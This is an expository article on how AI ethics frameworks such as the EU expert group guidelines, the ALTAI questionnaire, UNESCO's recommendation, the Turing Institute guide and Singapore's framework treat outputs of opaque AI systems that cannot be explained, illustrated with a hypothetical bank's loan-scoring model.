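# Explicability requirements for opaque AI systems in ethics-based frameworks

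## Opaque systems, explanations and the principle of explicability

Explicability is the ethical principle that people who build and run an AI system should be open about how it works, tell others what it is for and what it can do, and explain its decisions as far as they can. The term came into AI ethics in 2018, and by April 2019 it was one of four principles in the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Union. The principle is hard to apply to opaque systems, or black boxes, where people cannot tell why a given input led to a given output. Many AI systems now in use are opaque, often even to the engineers who built them.

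In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a model that scores loan applicants between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those it rates as more likely to repay. The bank lends to applicants who score 0.50 or above, and a typical applicant scores 0.60. One applicant, who has high debt and has only been in their job a short time, scores 0.30, and the bank refuses the loan. When this applicant asks why, they could be asking why they scored 0.20 below the lending threshold or why they scored 0.30 below the typical applicant.

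Lending is a common example in this literature. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) describes a learning algorithm that correlates earlier loan applicants' data, such as income, age and home address, with whether they repaid on time. The bank then applies those correlations to new applicants.

### Why a trained model can be opaque

Suppose the bank's model is a neural network. The applicant's details enter as numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer, until the last layer produces a score. Training sets the weights. The network scores a past applicant, a formula measures how far the score was from the actual outcome, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. These steps repeat over many applicants and many rounds.

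The training procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine learning course often have to program backpropagation themselves. The large set of weights that training produces is harder to understand. Developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, as Zednik explains, but they do not usually decide the value of any particular weight, so they may not know what it contributes.

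Developers can look up a network's weights, but this is of limited help because the weights interact nonlinearly. High debt might lower one applicant's score slightly and another's a great deal, depending on the rest of the application, and no single number in the network corresponds to that effect. Many networks also form internal representations of abstract features that do not map neatly onto individual weights, so a person who read the weights one at a time could miss the features that would explain the score. Zednik notes that developers, who can typically see all the values, are often the first to ask for more explanation.

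Opaque AI systems are well described as black boxes. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) compares the layers between input and output to the human mind as a behaviourist psychologist treats it, with the input and output observable but the process between them hidden.

Zednik takes a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. On this account, no system is opaque in itself. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where the person could not come to know the relevant elements at all. Whether they could depends on how much time, money and computing power they have, so better methods can make a system less opaque without anyone changing it.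 A lender who honestly said in 2019 that nobody could explain an output might therefore not be justified in saying so now.

### Complexity, secrecy and expertise

A system can be complicated without being opaque, though people often confuse the two. The software that calculates a country's income tax may be so large that no one person understands all of it, but somebody wrote each rule for a reason, and a clerk could trace a taxpayer's bill back through the rules that produced it. Complexity is also too loose an explanation for opacity in neural networks. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard considers five common properties of these networks and two kinds of opacity, and argues that each kind stems from only one of the properties. If this is right, at least three of the properties cause neither kind.

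Creel, a philosopher of science, distinguishes three forms of transparency: understanding the algorithm, the code that implements it, or a particular run of that code on particular hardware and data. An engineer looking for a programming error at the bank needs to understand the code, while the refused applicant is asking about one run. Creel advises seeking whichever form the task requires and accepting partial transparency where full transparency is out of reach.

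Trade secrecy is a different source of opacity. A bank could be using a ten-line scorecard and refusing to show it to anyone. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) calls this proprietary opacity, a term from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. The applicant gets no reason from either a secret scorecard or a neural network, but an order to disclose would quickly clear up the scorecard and do little for the network. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), even an expert who has the source code, the architecture, the trained parameters and all the training and testing data may find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision. Lenders are more comfortable saying that they can't explain a decision than that they won't, so any rule that makes allowances for unexplainable systems needs some way to detect lenders who are withholding an explanation they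 could give.

Opacity can also come from the user's lack of training. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about soldiers, follows the sociologist Jenna Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as to systems. A system may be understandable in principle but not to the person using it. Burrell calls part of this problem "technical illiteracy", and it can be remedied by better training or a plainer explanation. Machine learning often adds an opacity in principle that no amount of training removes. The bank's applicant may face all of these problems at once if the network is one that even experts can't understand, the company that owns it keeps it private, and it is explained, if at all, in technical terms the applicant never learned.

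### What kind of answer is an explanation?

Suppose the bank replies to the applicant with a leaflet. In it, the bank says that the model learned from past loans, takes account of income, debt and time in the job, and is tested every year. All of this may be true and worth knowing, but it is equally true for the applicant who scored 0.60. An output explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output for a particular case, so it has to include something that distinguishes the 0.30 from the 0.60. The leaflet includes nothing of this kind because it describes only the system in general. The annual test is a system-level measure, which is a safeguard that concerns the system as a whole. Documentation, audits and rights assessments are also system-level measures.

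The bank can produce an output explanation in two ways. It can use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. For example, a scorecard might subtract a fixed number of points for high debt and another for a short time in the job, so the explanation of any score is the sum. Or the bank can keep its opaque network and apply a separate method afterwards to work out what drove the score, which gives a post hoc explanation. Zednik describes the choice as one between avoiding the black box problem and trying to solve it. The scorecard's explanation is the calculation itself, but a post hoc explanation is separate from the calculation and can misdescribe it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what drove the output.

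Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not be what the applicant wants. "Your debt pulled the score down" explains what happened, but not whether a bank should turn people away for that much debt. That requires a justification, meaning reasons that show a decision to be acceptable, whether or not they caused it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, includes both in transparency, which covers knowing why a model behaved as it did in a specific context and being able to justify the process and the outcome. A decision can have one without the other. If the network marked the applicant down for living in a poor district, the bank could have a complete explanation and no justification. A loan officer who looks at the debt and agrees that the refusal was sensible has a justification, but may not know whether debt affected the 0.30.

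The explanation needed depends partly on who is asking. Zednik borrows a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues, whose example was also a loan model. Some people enter the data, others make the decision, others are subject to it, and examiners check the system or investigate it after something has gone wrong. In the invented case, four people or bodies would want rather different things from an explanation.

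| Who | What they would want to know | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Why 0.30? Were my details right? What would have got me to 0.50? | An output explanation in plain words |
| The loan officer | Can I rely on this score for this person, or should I overrule it? | An output explanation, and the model's known weak spots |
| An auditor | How often is the model wrong, and for which groups? Can I reproduce the 0.30? | Records, test results and access to the system |
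| A court | Did the bank breach a legal duty? Did that cause the applicant's loss, and who answers for it? | Evidence about this case and about the system, and the bank's justification |

An auditor can do a lot of work without learning why this applicant scored 0.30, but the auditor's file is of little use to the applicant. In court, the problem is causation. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* expects opacity to remain one of the most serious obstacles for victims who must prove causation, despite efforts to build interpretable systems and post hoc explanation methods.

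### An ethical principle, and where it came from

An ethics-based framework is a set of principles, usually voluntary, for how people ought to develop and use AI beyond what the law requires. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compares complying with the law to playing by the rules, and acting ethically as well to playing well enough to win. The refused applicant cannot take the bank to court for ignoring an ethics guideline, only for breaking a law, such as one on data protection or discrimination.

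*AI4People* was the report of a European project of the same name, with a committee of twelve experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Many sets of AI principles existed by 2018, and the committee set out to consolidate them. It examined six sets, including the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and a code proposed by a House of Lords committee, and counted 47 principles in all. Most of them fitted under four headings familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. The documents also called for people to be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them, under names that ranged from "transparency" to "intelligibility". The committee made this a fifth principle and named it explicability.

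Floridi and colleagues divide explicability into intelligibility, an answer to "how does it work?", and accountability, an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?" A bank could provide one without the other, by publishing its full scorecard but giving customers nobody to complain to, or by putting a named director in charge of a network that no one understands.

"How does it work?" is about the system, and neither question, as worded, is about the applicant's 0.30. But on justice, the committee wrote that holding people to account for a bad outcome requires "some understanding of why this outcome arose", which sounds much more like an explanation of the output. Its recommendation that individuals be able to get a clear explanation of "the decision-making process" could mean either kind. So it was unclear from the start whether the principle required an explanation of the system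 or of its output.

The committee presented explicability as the principle that makes the other four workable. People have to understand what good or harm a system does before they can call it beneficial, and they need to know how it would act in their place before they can sensibly hand it a decision. Some critics reply that something valuable only for the sake of the other four is a means to them, not a principle in its own right. This objection has a practical consequence, because if an explanation matters only for what it secures, another measure that secured the same things would do just as well.

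In June 2018, the European Commission set up its own group of 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December, less than a month after *AI4People*, and adopted all five of that paper's principles, with credit. The motto for explicability was "Operate transparently". It meant that people with different levels of expertise should be able to audit and understand the technology, and that developers should be open about their intentions. The group also called explicability a precondition for informed consent. A footnote defines the borrowed term a little carelessly, giving its two sides as intelligibility and "explainability", where Floridi's committee had written accountability. The passage on explicability makes no separate provision for a system whose outputs nobody can explain.

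A six-week consultation on the draft guidelines brought in more than 500 comments. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group for the Commission, describes what followed in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Many commenters complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to keep binding rules away. The group had a small legal task force review the text. In the draft, trustworthy AI had to have an ethical purpose and be technically robust. The final version changed this to three separate conditions, that it be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines stayed voluntary because expert groups of this kind cannot make law. But in June 2019 the same experts advised the EU to consider making traceability and auditability compulsory for systems that can seriously affect people's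 lives.

The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019 with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They no longer included beneficence, which Smuha lists among the group's most controversial points. Explicability fed into a more concrete requirement of transparency. The summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page says explanations should be given "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned", so an applicant and an auditor may receive different ones. Under the final text, when nobody can explain a black box's output, those responsible may have to offer traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities instead, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

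## The rule in the EU guidelines, step by step

The expert group's rule for opaque systems takes up one paragraph on page 13 of the April 2019 guidelines. It reads more like a statement of principle than a set of instructions, but someone at the bank who wanted to follow it would have to do roughly this:

1. Explain the model's decisions, "to the extent possible", to the people they directly or indirectly affect.
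2. If nobody can explain why the model produced a particular output, and which combination of inputs contributed to it, treat the model as a black box that needs "special attention".
3. Consider substitute measures. The experts named traceability (being able to follow a decision back through the data and the processing), auditability (being able to have someone assess the algorithm, the data and the design) and open communication about what the system can do.
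4. Check the rights condition, which is that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.
5. Fit the effort to the context and to how serious the consequences would be if the output were wrong.

The experts wanted explanations for a practical reason, which was that people cannot properly contest a decision without them.

Step 5 has to come first in practice because it determines how much work the other steps deserve. In footnote 33, the experts contrasted a system that recommends the wrong products to a shopper, which raises little ethical concern, with one that evaluates whether a convicted offender should get parole. Lending falls somewhere between these extremes, but the footnote doesn't show where. The experts also measured severity only by the consequences of a wrong output. Someone may also lose a house because of a correct score of 0.30, but that counts only as part of the "context".

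### What counts as impossible

The experts wrote that explaining an output is "not always possible". A bank could rely on those words for at least three reasons. Perhaps nobody knows how to explain what this kind of network does. Perhaps the bank could switch to a model it can explain, but expects more bad loans as a result. Or perhaps a supplier owns the network and refuses to let anyone inspect it.

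The paragraph fits the technical reason best, since it mentions black boxes and input factors but not cost or ownership. The guidelines deal with cost separately. On page 18 the experts acknowledged that making a system easier to explain may make it less accurate, and they wrote a procedure for handling this trade-off. There would be no trade-off to handle if an explanation counted as impossible whenever it reduced accuracy.

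Secrecy is an even weaker reason not to explain a decision, since a supplier with a secret scorecard could still explain every score it gives. The High-Level Expert Group on AI allowed some secrecy, but only in connection with audits. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the group's questionnaire for self-assessment against the guidelines, notes that information about business models and intellectual property need not be openly available for a system to be auditable.

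Even the technical reason leaves a gap, because the guidelines refer to explaining why "a model" generated an output, which suggests that the test applies to whatever model the bank uses. A bank that replaced its scorecard with a neural network would move from step 1 to step 2, and nothing in the paragraph obliges it to show that it needed the network. A stricter assessor would ask whether the bank could have explained the 0.30 if it had used any other model adequate for lending. If a scorecard would have allowed this, an explanation was possible and the bank chose to do without it.

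It is also unclear which kind of explanation the bank would have to be unable to produce. In *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things that can technically count as explaining an algorithm. A descriptive explanation traces every step from input to output, like a software log, and usually only coding specialists can read it. A logical explanation reconstructs the reason for each step, so that engineers can show that the output follows from the input and that the program meets its specification. An argumentative explanation gives the ultimate reasons for the output, which must include both the data and the procedure. Their example is an election, where the result depends on the ballots and on how the majority is computed. They expect argumentative explanations to become problematic when a system includes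 a black box.

The bank could log every multiplication that led to the 0.30 and have a complete descriptive explanation. It would still be at step 2, because it could not tell from the log which facts about the applicant mattered or why. This helps explain why traceability serves as a substitute. In its 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence conceded that traceability cannot always show why a system reached a decision, but can show how the decision came about.

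### Who requires the substitutes, and when they are enough

According to the paragraph, substitute measures "may be required" when an output can't be explained. The experts didn't specify who would require them. Because the guidelines are voluntary, the decision falls first to the bank, which has an obvious interest in the answer. A regulator or a large customer could require the measures, but only by adopting the rule as its own.

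The word "may" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a shopping site needs no substitutes while a parole system needs all of them, which would fit step 5 well. It could equally mean that a lender can decide for itself whether to provide any. The experts gave their three measures as examples, so a bank might offer only one of them, or something else, and still claim to have followed the rule.

The rights condition is firmer. The guidelines list traceability, auditability and communication in brackets as examples of "other explicability measures". Respect for fundamental rights comes after the brackets, in a clause that begins "provided that", so it limits when the substitutes are enough and isn't a fourth substitute. The bank can't just tell the applicant that it respects everyone's rights, because it would still owe them whatever substitutes the case called for. Even excellent records wouldn't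 be enough if the network discriminated.

The sensible reading of the sentence is that substitutes are good enough only where the system respects fundamental rights. Taken literally, it would require substitutes from systems that respect rights and nothing from systems that violate them, which the experts can't have meant. They didn't say what should happen when a system violates rights, although lawfulness is one of their three conditions for trustworthy AI, and such a system would normally fail that condition too.

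"As a whole" is harder to interpret. A network might treat applicants fairly on average and still mark down one small group for no good reason. Some assessors would pass it for its good overall record. Others would say that a system that violates anyone's rights doesn't respect rights as a whole. This seems closer to how rights normally work, since treating most people fairly doesn't excuse discriminating against someone else. It is also not obvious that anyone could check the condition without explaining individual outputs.

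### The demand for an explanation on page 18

Five pages after the paragraph on explicability, the experts discussed explanations again under transparency, one of their seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They wrote that whenever a system has a significant impact on people's lives, it should be possible to demand a suitable explanation of its decision-making process. The explanation should be timely and suit the person who gets it. This time they did not add "to the extent possible" or make an exception for black boxes.

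A loan refusal has a significant impact on many people's lives. Under page 13 of the guidelines, the bank may be able to offer records and an audit instead of an explanation, but under page 18 the applicant can demand an explanation.

The two passages are compatible if "decision-making process" means the process in general. Kirat and colleagues describe a distinction in machine learning between global explanations, which cover a whole algorithm, and local ones, which cover a specific decision. If page 18 requires a global explanation and page 13 is about local ones, a bank with an opaque network could satisfy both. It would tell the applicant what data the network uses, how the bank trained it and what happens to the score, and then offer the substitutes because it can't explain the 0.30. The experts' definitions partly support this reading. In the 2018 draft, they described explainability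 as the capability to "describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms" by which systems make decisions. In the glossary of the 2020 questionnaire, a system is intelligible if someone can explain its "functionality and operations" in non-technical terms to a person without the relevant skills, and a good leaflet might be enough for that.

On a stricter reading the passages do conflict, and page 18 prevails whenever the impact is significant. The bank would then have to explain the 0.30 or stop using the network, and the allowance for black boxes would cover only systems with minor effects. A person who demands an explanation has usually just received a decision and wants to know about it. The experts also listed the design choices and the reasons for deploying the system as separate things to explain, so they must have wanted something beyond those. In a part on technical methods, in both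 the draft and the final text, they wrote that people must be able to understand why a system behaved as it did for it to be trustworthy. They added that this was still an open challenge for neural networks, so a strictly literal reading would have implied in 2019 that no neural network was trustworthy.

The wording of page 18 tends to support the milder reading, while the purpose of explicability tends to support the stricter one. If explanations are meant to let people contest decisions, an account that is equally true of every applicant gives a refused applicant very little to use. But the stricter reading would leave the rule on page 13 with almost no effect. The rule would mostly excuse people from explaining shopping recommendations, which few shoppers would ask them to explain anyway. The law was not much help in choosing between the readings. Kirat and colleagues knew of no general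 definition of explainability in European or French legislation, although both require algorithmic decisions to be explainable.

Kirat and colleagues also point out that "the decision" can be ambiguous. When an algorithm calculates a credit score and passes it to a bank employee, the algorithm has in one sense decided the score. For the employee, the score is a recommendation, and the employee makes the final decision to lend or refuse. They note that the law on explainability focuses on this final decision. The bank in the loan case could explain its final decision accurately by telling the applicant that they scored 0.30 and needed 0.50. That explanation would be almost useless to the applicant, who still wouldn't know why they scored 0.30.

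### When explanation conflicts with another aim

Page 20 of the guidelines sets out a procedure for conflicts between the seven requirements. A bank would have to follow this procedure if its most accurate model was also its least explainable. The bank should first identify the interests and values at stake, which here include the applicant's interest in contesting a loan refusal and everyone's interest in accurate lending. It should then openly acknowledge the conflict and evaluate each option by the risk it poses to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. Whoever chooses must give reasons, document them, answer for the choice and keep it under review. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the bank should not go ahead with the system "in that form".

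That last instruction is the closest the experts came to a prohibition. Because it rules out the system only "in that form", the bank can try again with another model or a narrower use. It might use the network to approve loans automatically but have a person decide every case the network would refuse. The weak point is that the experts set no threshold for "acceptable", and in a voluntary scheme the organisation that wants to use the system also decides whether the trade-off is acceptable. Still, the bank has to write down its reasons, so an outsider who later obtained the file could at least challenge them.

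### From the draft to the questionnaire

Three versions of the experts' work, published over nineteen months, treat these matters rather differently.

| | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines | July 2020 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output nobody can explain | No separate provision under explicability | Substitute measures, subject to the rights condition | The same rule, but no question on whether it applies |
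| Decisions with a significant impact | Laypersons should understand "the causality" of the process | People can demand a suitable explanation | Questions on explaining decisions to "users" |
| Conflicts between aims | "No set way" to deal with them, but document them | Identify, evaluate, choose with reasons, document | Much the same |
| No acceptable trade-off | No instruction | Do not proceed in that form | No instruction |

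The draft gave the applicant more in one respect, because its principle of explicability let individuals and groups request evidence of the factors involved in a prediction. The draft checklist also had developers document what the algorithm would decide in different cases, such as for other subgroups. A bank that did this thoroughly might have been able to tell the applicant what score they would have had with less debt.

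Loi and colleagues responded to the draft together with AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decision-making. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (Loi, 2019) asks for a procedure to settle trade-offs and for guidance on what should happen when transparency conflicts with trade secrets or with the privacy of the people in the data. It also warns that if every system has to be traceable and auditable, most current AI development could turn out to be a dead end, because neural networks and other black boxes do not comply, and it asks the group to clarify how to tackle this.

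The April text contains both a trade-off procedure and a rule for black boxes. Many people had commented on the draft, so it would be rash to credit these changes to one response. The experts recommended traceability and auditability for black boxes, although Loi and his colleagues had just listed both as things black boxes could not provide. The most likely explanation is that the two sides meant different things by traceability. An opaque network fails if tracing a decision means understanding how the network reached it, but almost any network can pass if it means keeping the inputs, the model version and the output on file. The experts' fallback works only in the second sense, so a bank that relies on it should not suggest to its customers that it can explain how the network reached a decision.

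The guidelines came with a trial checklist, which developers and other interested parties tested in the second half of 2019. More than 350 took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) page, and the group also interviewed fifty organisations in depth. The final questionnaire came out on 17 July 2020.

The questionnaire restates the rule on black boxes almost word for word, with a few important changes. Decisions now "must be explained to and understood by" the people they affect, as far as possible, which is much more demanding than making them explainable. But the need for explanation now depends on the consequences of inaccurate output "to human life", which is ambiguous. The phrase could mean people's lives in general, which would leave the rule unchanged, or danger to life, in which case a loan refusal would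 create little need for explanation.

Only two questions follow under explainability: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users to check that they understand those decisions. The glossary defines a user as someone who uses, supports or maintains the product, and gives system administrators and software professionals as examples. A person affected by the system, such as someone whose benefits depend on it, is a "subject". In the loan case, the loan officer is a user and the applicant is a subject. The bank could therefore answer yes to both questions by explaining every score to its loan officers and surveying them monthly, without telling the applicant anything.

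This looks like an oversight. The introduction to the same two questions is about people "directly and indirectly affected" and their ability to contest decisions. The experts also mention subjects elsewhere in the questionnaire, for example when they ask whether subjects know that an algorithm produced a decision. But an organisation filling in the questionnaire will answer only the questions as written, whatever the experts intended.

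None of the questions covers whether the system is a black box, why an explanation is impossible or who established that it was. Other questions cover the substitutes, and these apply to every system. Under traceability, the bank has to consider whether it can trace which data and model or rules led to a decision, and whether it logs decisions adequately. Under accountability, it has to consider whether independent third parties can audit the system. The bank would therefore consider the substitutes anyway, but nobody would ask it to connect them to the missing explanation.

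The High-Level Expert Group on AI moved the rights condition to the front: an organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using the questionnaire. The suggested questions cover discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression, and several are about whether the organisation has processes to test for problems and correct them. This order makes sense because a bank that found its network discriminated could stop before starting the questionnaire. But an organisation can have these processes and still use a system that discriminates, and the rule on page 13 requires the system itself to respect rights.

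The experts dropped the instruction not to proceed from the questionnaire. They kept the advice to identify, evaluate and document trade-offs, but a bank could follow it, produce a well-reasoned file and still go ahead. Organisations may also pick the elements they find relevant and add their own, and the experts expressly gave no guarantee that a system assessed in this way meets the requirements. The questionnaire is a reasonable way to get a company's lawyers and engineers talking, which is roughly what the group intended, but a completed copy is not evidence that the bank has met the rule.

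### The refused loan under the rule

Suppose the bank could go back to its old scorecard. In tests on last year's applications, the network misjudged 8 applicants in 100 and the scorecard misjudged 10. The bank asks a compliance officer and an outside auditor to apply the guidelines to the 0.30. Both are competent and honest and have read the guidelines closely.

They roughly agree that a wrong refusal is much worse than a bad shopping recommendation but not as bad as wrongly keeping someone in prison. They also agree that the bank can't use secrecy as an excuse, since it owns the network.

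The compliance officer and the auditor disagree about whether an explanation is possible. The officer considers only the network. Nobody can reliably say which inputs produced the 0.30, so the officer moves on to the substitutes. The auditor considers the task, which the bank could also have done with the scorecard. The bank could then have explained this applicant's score exactly, so in the auditor's view an explanation was possible, and the bank gave it up for two fewer mistakes per hundred applicants.

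The compliance officer then checks the substitutes. The bank has kept the application, the version of the network and the score. An outside firm can examine the system, and the leaflet accurately describes what the network does and how often it is wrong. The auditor accepts all of this but points out that none of it would help the applicant contest the refusal.

On the rights condition, the compliance officer concludes that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights, because its error rates are similar for men and women and for the larger ethnic groups. The auditor asks about smaller groups, for which the bank has too few cases to measure error rates. Neither has found discrimination, but they disagree about whether the bank has to show that there is none, and the guidelines don't assign the burden of proof.

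The compliance officer and the auditor both accept that the refusal has a significant impact, so the rule on page 18 applies. The compliance officer provides a clear account of how the network was trained and used. The auditor says the applicant demanded an explanation but received only a description.

The last step is the trade-off procedure, in which the compliance officer and the auditor use the same numbers. The compliance officer writes that two fewer errors per hundred means fewer wrongful refusals and fewer loans that people can't repay, and recommends keeping the network and reviewing it after a year. The auditor writes that some of the people the network wrongly refuses will never find out what went wrong, that a slightly less accurate scorecard would let them find out, and that the network should not proceed in that form. Both have identified the interests, weighed them and documented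 their reasons, as the guidelines require, but their recommendations are opposite.

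## How other frameworks treat outputs that cannot be explained

The compliance officer and the auditor disagreed mainly because the EU guidelines don't say whether a bank must try an explainable model before using an opaque one. Other frameworks are clearer on this point, but they differ on what should happen when an output can't be explained. UNESCO's recommendation calls for an explanation of every decision that has serious effects and makes no exception for black boxes. The Alan Turing Institute's guidance for the UK public sector allows a black box only when other tools can explain its outputs well enough. Singapore's framework accepts evidence that the system behaves consistently instead. The OECD principles call for an explanation where feasible and name no alternative. All of these frameworks are voluntary.

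### No exception for black boxes

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2021, has the strictest wording. If an AI application affects someone in a way that is "not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk", they should get a meaningful explanation with any decision that led to that effect. People should also be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision. Someone who lost their house because they were refused a loan would have a good claim to all of this.

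The Recommendation also calls for audits, traceability and impact assessments, but these don't replace the explanation. Developers also have to justify their choice of AI method by showing that it is appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim. This supports the auditor, because the bank would have to defend its use of the neural network in particular, not just automated lending in general.

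UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence does not ban systems whose outputs cannot be explained. It says an explanation is needed "for the outcome to be considered transparent". Read literally, this means that a lender who can't explain a decision has made one that isn't transparent, but it doesn't follow that the lender has to stop using the system. The Recommendation is more direct about social scoring and mass surveillance, saying that AI should not be used for either. On opacity, it says that a lack of transparency can undermine the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy, and that it limits the areas where these systems can legally be used, but it does not list those areas.

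One of the six principles in the World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) is to ensure "transparency, explainability and intelligibility", with no exception for black boxes either. ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, endorsed the same six principles in a document that it describes as informative, with no mandatory provisions.

*The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* describes the black-box nature of AI as a significant barrier for the authorities who assess whether medical products are safe and effective. Hogenhout (2021), in *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations*, a staff paper that isn't official UN policy, likewise warns that a black box may fail to meet regulatory standards such as auditability. The EU experts were more optimistic about audits, since their rule offers an audit as a substitute when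 nobody can explain the output.

### The Turing Institute's sequence

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) sets out the most detailed procedure for deciding whether to use a black box. The guide is for public bodies, but the bank could follow it with little adjustment.

The procedure begins well before anyone chooses a model. The team looks at what the tool will do, how much harm it could cause and what kind of explanation people in that field already expect. If the new system would replace an older one, the team should also assess how well the old one performs and how easy it is to interpret. The bank would therefore have to begin by assessing its scorecard, which misjudges 10 applicants in 100 and lets the bank explain every score.

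Next, the team should use standard interpretable techniques "when possible". Leslie's examples include decision trees, rule lists and logistic regression. Systems that classify images, recognise speech or detect anomalies in video may have to handle hundreds of thousands or even millions of dimensions, where developers hit what Leslie calls an "interpretability wall". Loan applications are much simpler, with well-structured and meaningful data such as income, debt and time in the job. Leslie expects interpretable techniques to be the better choice more often for this kind of data. The bank would probably struggle to justify its network at this stage on the basis of two fewer errors per hundred applicants, although the guide leaves room for judgement.

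A team that still wants a black box has three more steps to complete.

As a general policy, Leslie says teams should use black boxes only if they have thoroughly weighed the impacts and risks in advance and concluded that the use case supports it. They also need supplementary interpretability tools that explain the system to a degree that suits the field and is "reasonably sufficient to mitigate its potential risks". The natural reading is that teams must meet both conditions, so they should not use a black box if no tool is good enough.

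The main difference from the EU rule is that the bank couldn't meet the second condition with good records and an outside audit. Leslie wants those too, but as part of being open about the process, which is separate from explaining outcomes.

A complete log of the network's calculations wouldn't meet the requirement either. Leslie classes that as a formal explanation, but the team needs a "semantic" one, which gives the role each part plays in producing the output. Ideally, the people affected should be able to see how the factors behind a decision count as evidence for it, as they could if a person had reasoned it out.

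When the team considers the available tools, it asks whether each one would help staff make better judgements and give affected people a sound account of the output, whether those people would understand the outcome well enough, and how the tool might mislead or confuse them. It then decides whether to study the network's internal parts, probe the network from outside, build in a component that describes the results, or work out which changes to the input would have led to a different decision.

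The team also has to decide whether to explain single outputs or the whole model. Leslie advises thinking "local-first", which means starting with single outputs. Under this advice, the bank would have to start by explaining the 0.30 output. It couldn't rely on a general account of its network, though it might be able to under page 18 of the EU guidelines.

The team writes a plan for explaining the outcomes, covering which strategies it will use and when, how it will deliver the explanations in plain language, when it will check its progress and who is responsible for each task. Leslie recommends starting with the needs of the most disadvantaged people. An explanation that satisfies a technician can be useless to everyone else. Even a simple type of model, such as a linear regression, can become hard to follow if it has ten thousand variables, because nobody could keep track of what each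 one contributes.

The second step is the weak point of this sequence. Leslie warns that many post hoc explanations misrepresent parts of the model and can produce misleading results. Yet a black box is acceptable only if tools can explain it, and many of the available tools have this flaw. Leslie tells the team to ask how a tool might mislead people, but doesn't require them to measure how faithfully it represents the model, and lets them decide what is "reasonably sufficient". A bank could therefore follow every step in good faith and still give the applicant a clear, plausible but wrong explanation of the 0.30.

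### Singapore's substitutes

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) has a different fallback from the EU experts' for systems that can't be explained. *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes* dates the second edition of the PDPC's Model AI Governance Framework to 21 January 2020. Singapore has since added separate frameworks for generative AI and AI agents, but Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) still lists the 2020 edition for predictive systems, which would include a loan model.

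If current technology offers no practical way to explain a model, an organisation may choose to record evidence of its repeatability instead, meaning that the system consistently makes the same decision in the same scenario. The PDPC acknowledges that repeatability isn't equivalent to an explanation, but expects it to give people more confidence in the system.

In the loan case, the bank would enter the same application several times and check that it always scored 0.30. A trained network that involves no randomness will pass this test almost automatically, even if it consistently treats applicants unfairly, so the result is of very little use to the refused applicant. The test is more informative for systems that do involve randomness, as many text generators do.

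Two of the PDPC's other suggestions are more useful to the applicant. One is counterfactual fairness testing, in which the bank changes a sensitive attribute such as race or gender and checks that the decision stays the same. This would catch a network that used gender directly, but it could miss one that inferred gender from other details in the application if the bank left those unchanged. The other is to use models that can detect when a case contains something unfamiliar and pass it to a person. *The Right to Explanation in AI* summarises a related principle from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an explanation should make the system's limits clear, for instance by noting that a blurry image makes a decision uncertain.

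Organisations can also respond to an unexplainable algorithm by explaining how they use its predictions to make the decision. In the loan case, this would again tell the applicant little more than that they needed a score of 0.50.

Traceability and auditability, two of the substitutes in the EU rule, have a much smaller role in Singapore. The PDPC describes them as more resource-intensive measures that may be relevant to specific features or scenarios, but treats explainability, or repeatability where a model is hard to explain, as close to essential. It would also help a supplier with a secret scorecard more than the EU rule does, because it accepts that disclosing information about an algorithm may be unreasonable if this would help fraudsters or expose confidential business information.

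But the PDPC also gives one of the best examples of an explanation in any of these frameworks: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". It says such a statement may be more useful than an explicit description of the model's logic. A bank that could truthfully give such an explanation might not need the fallback.

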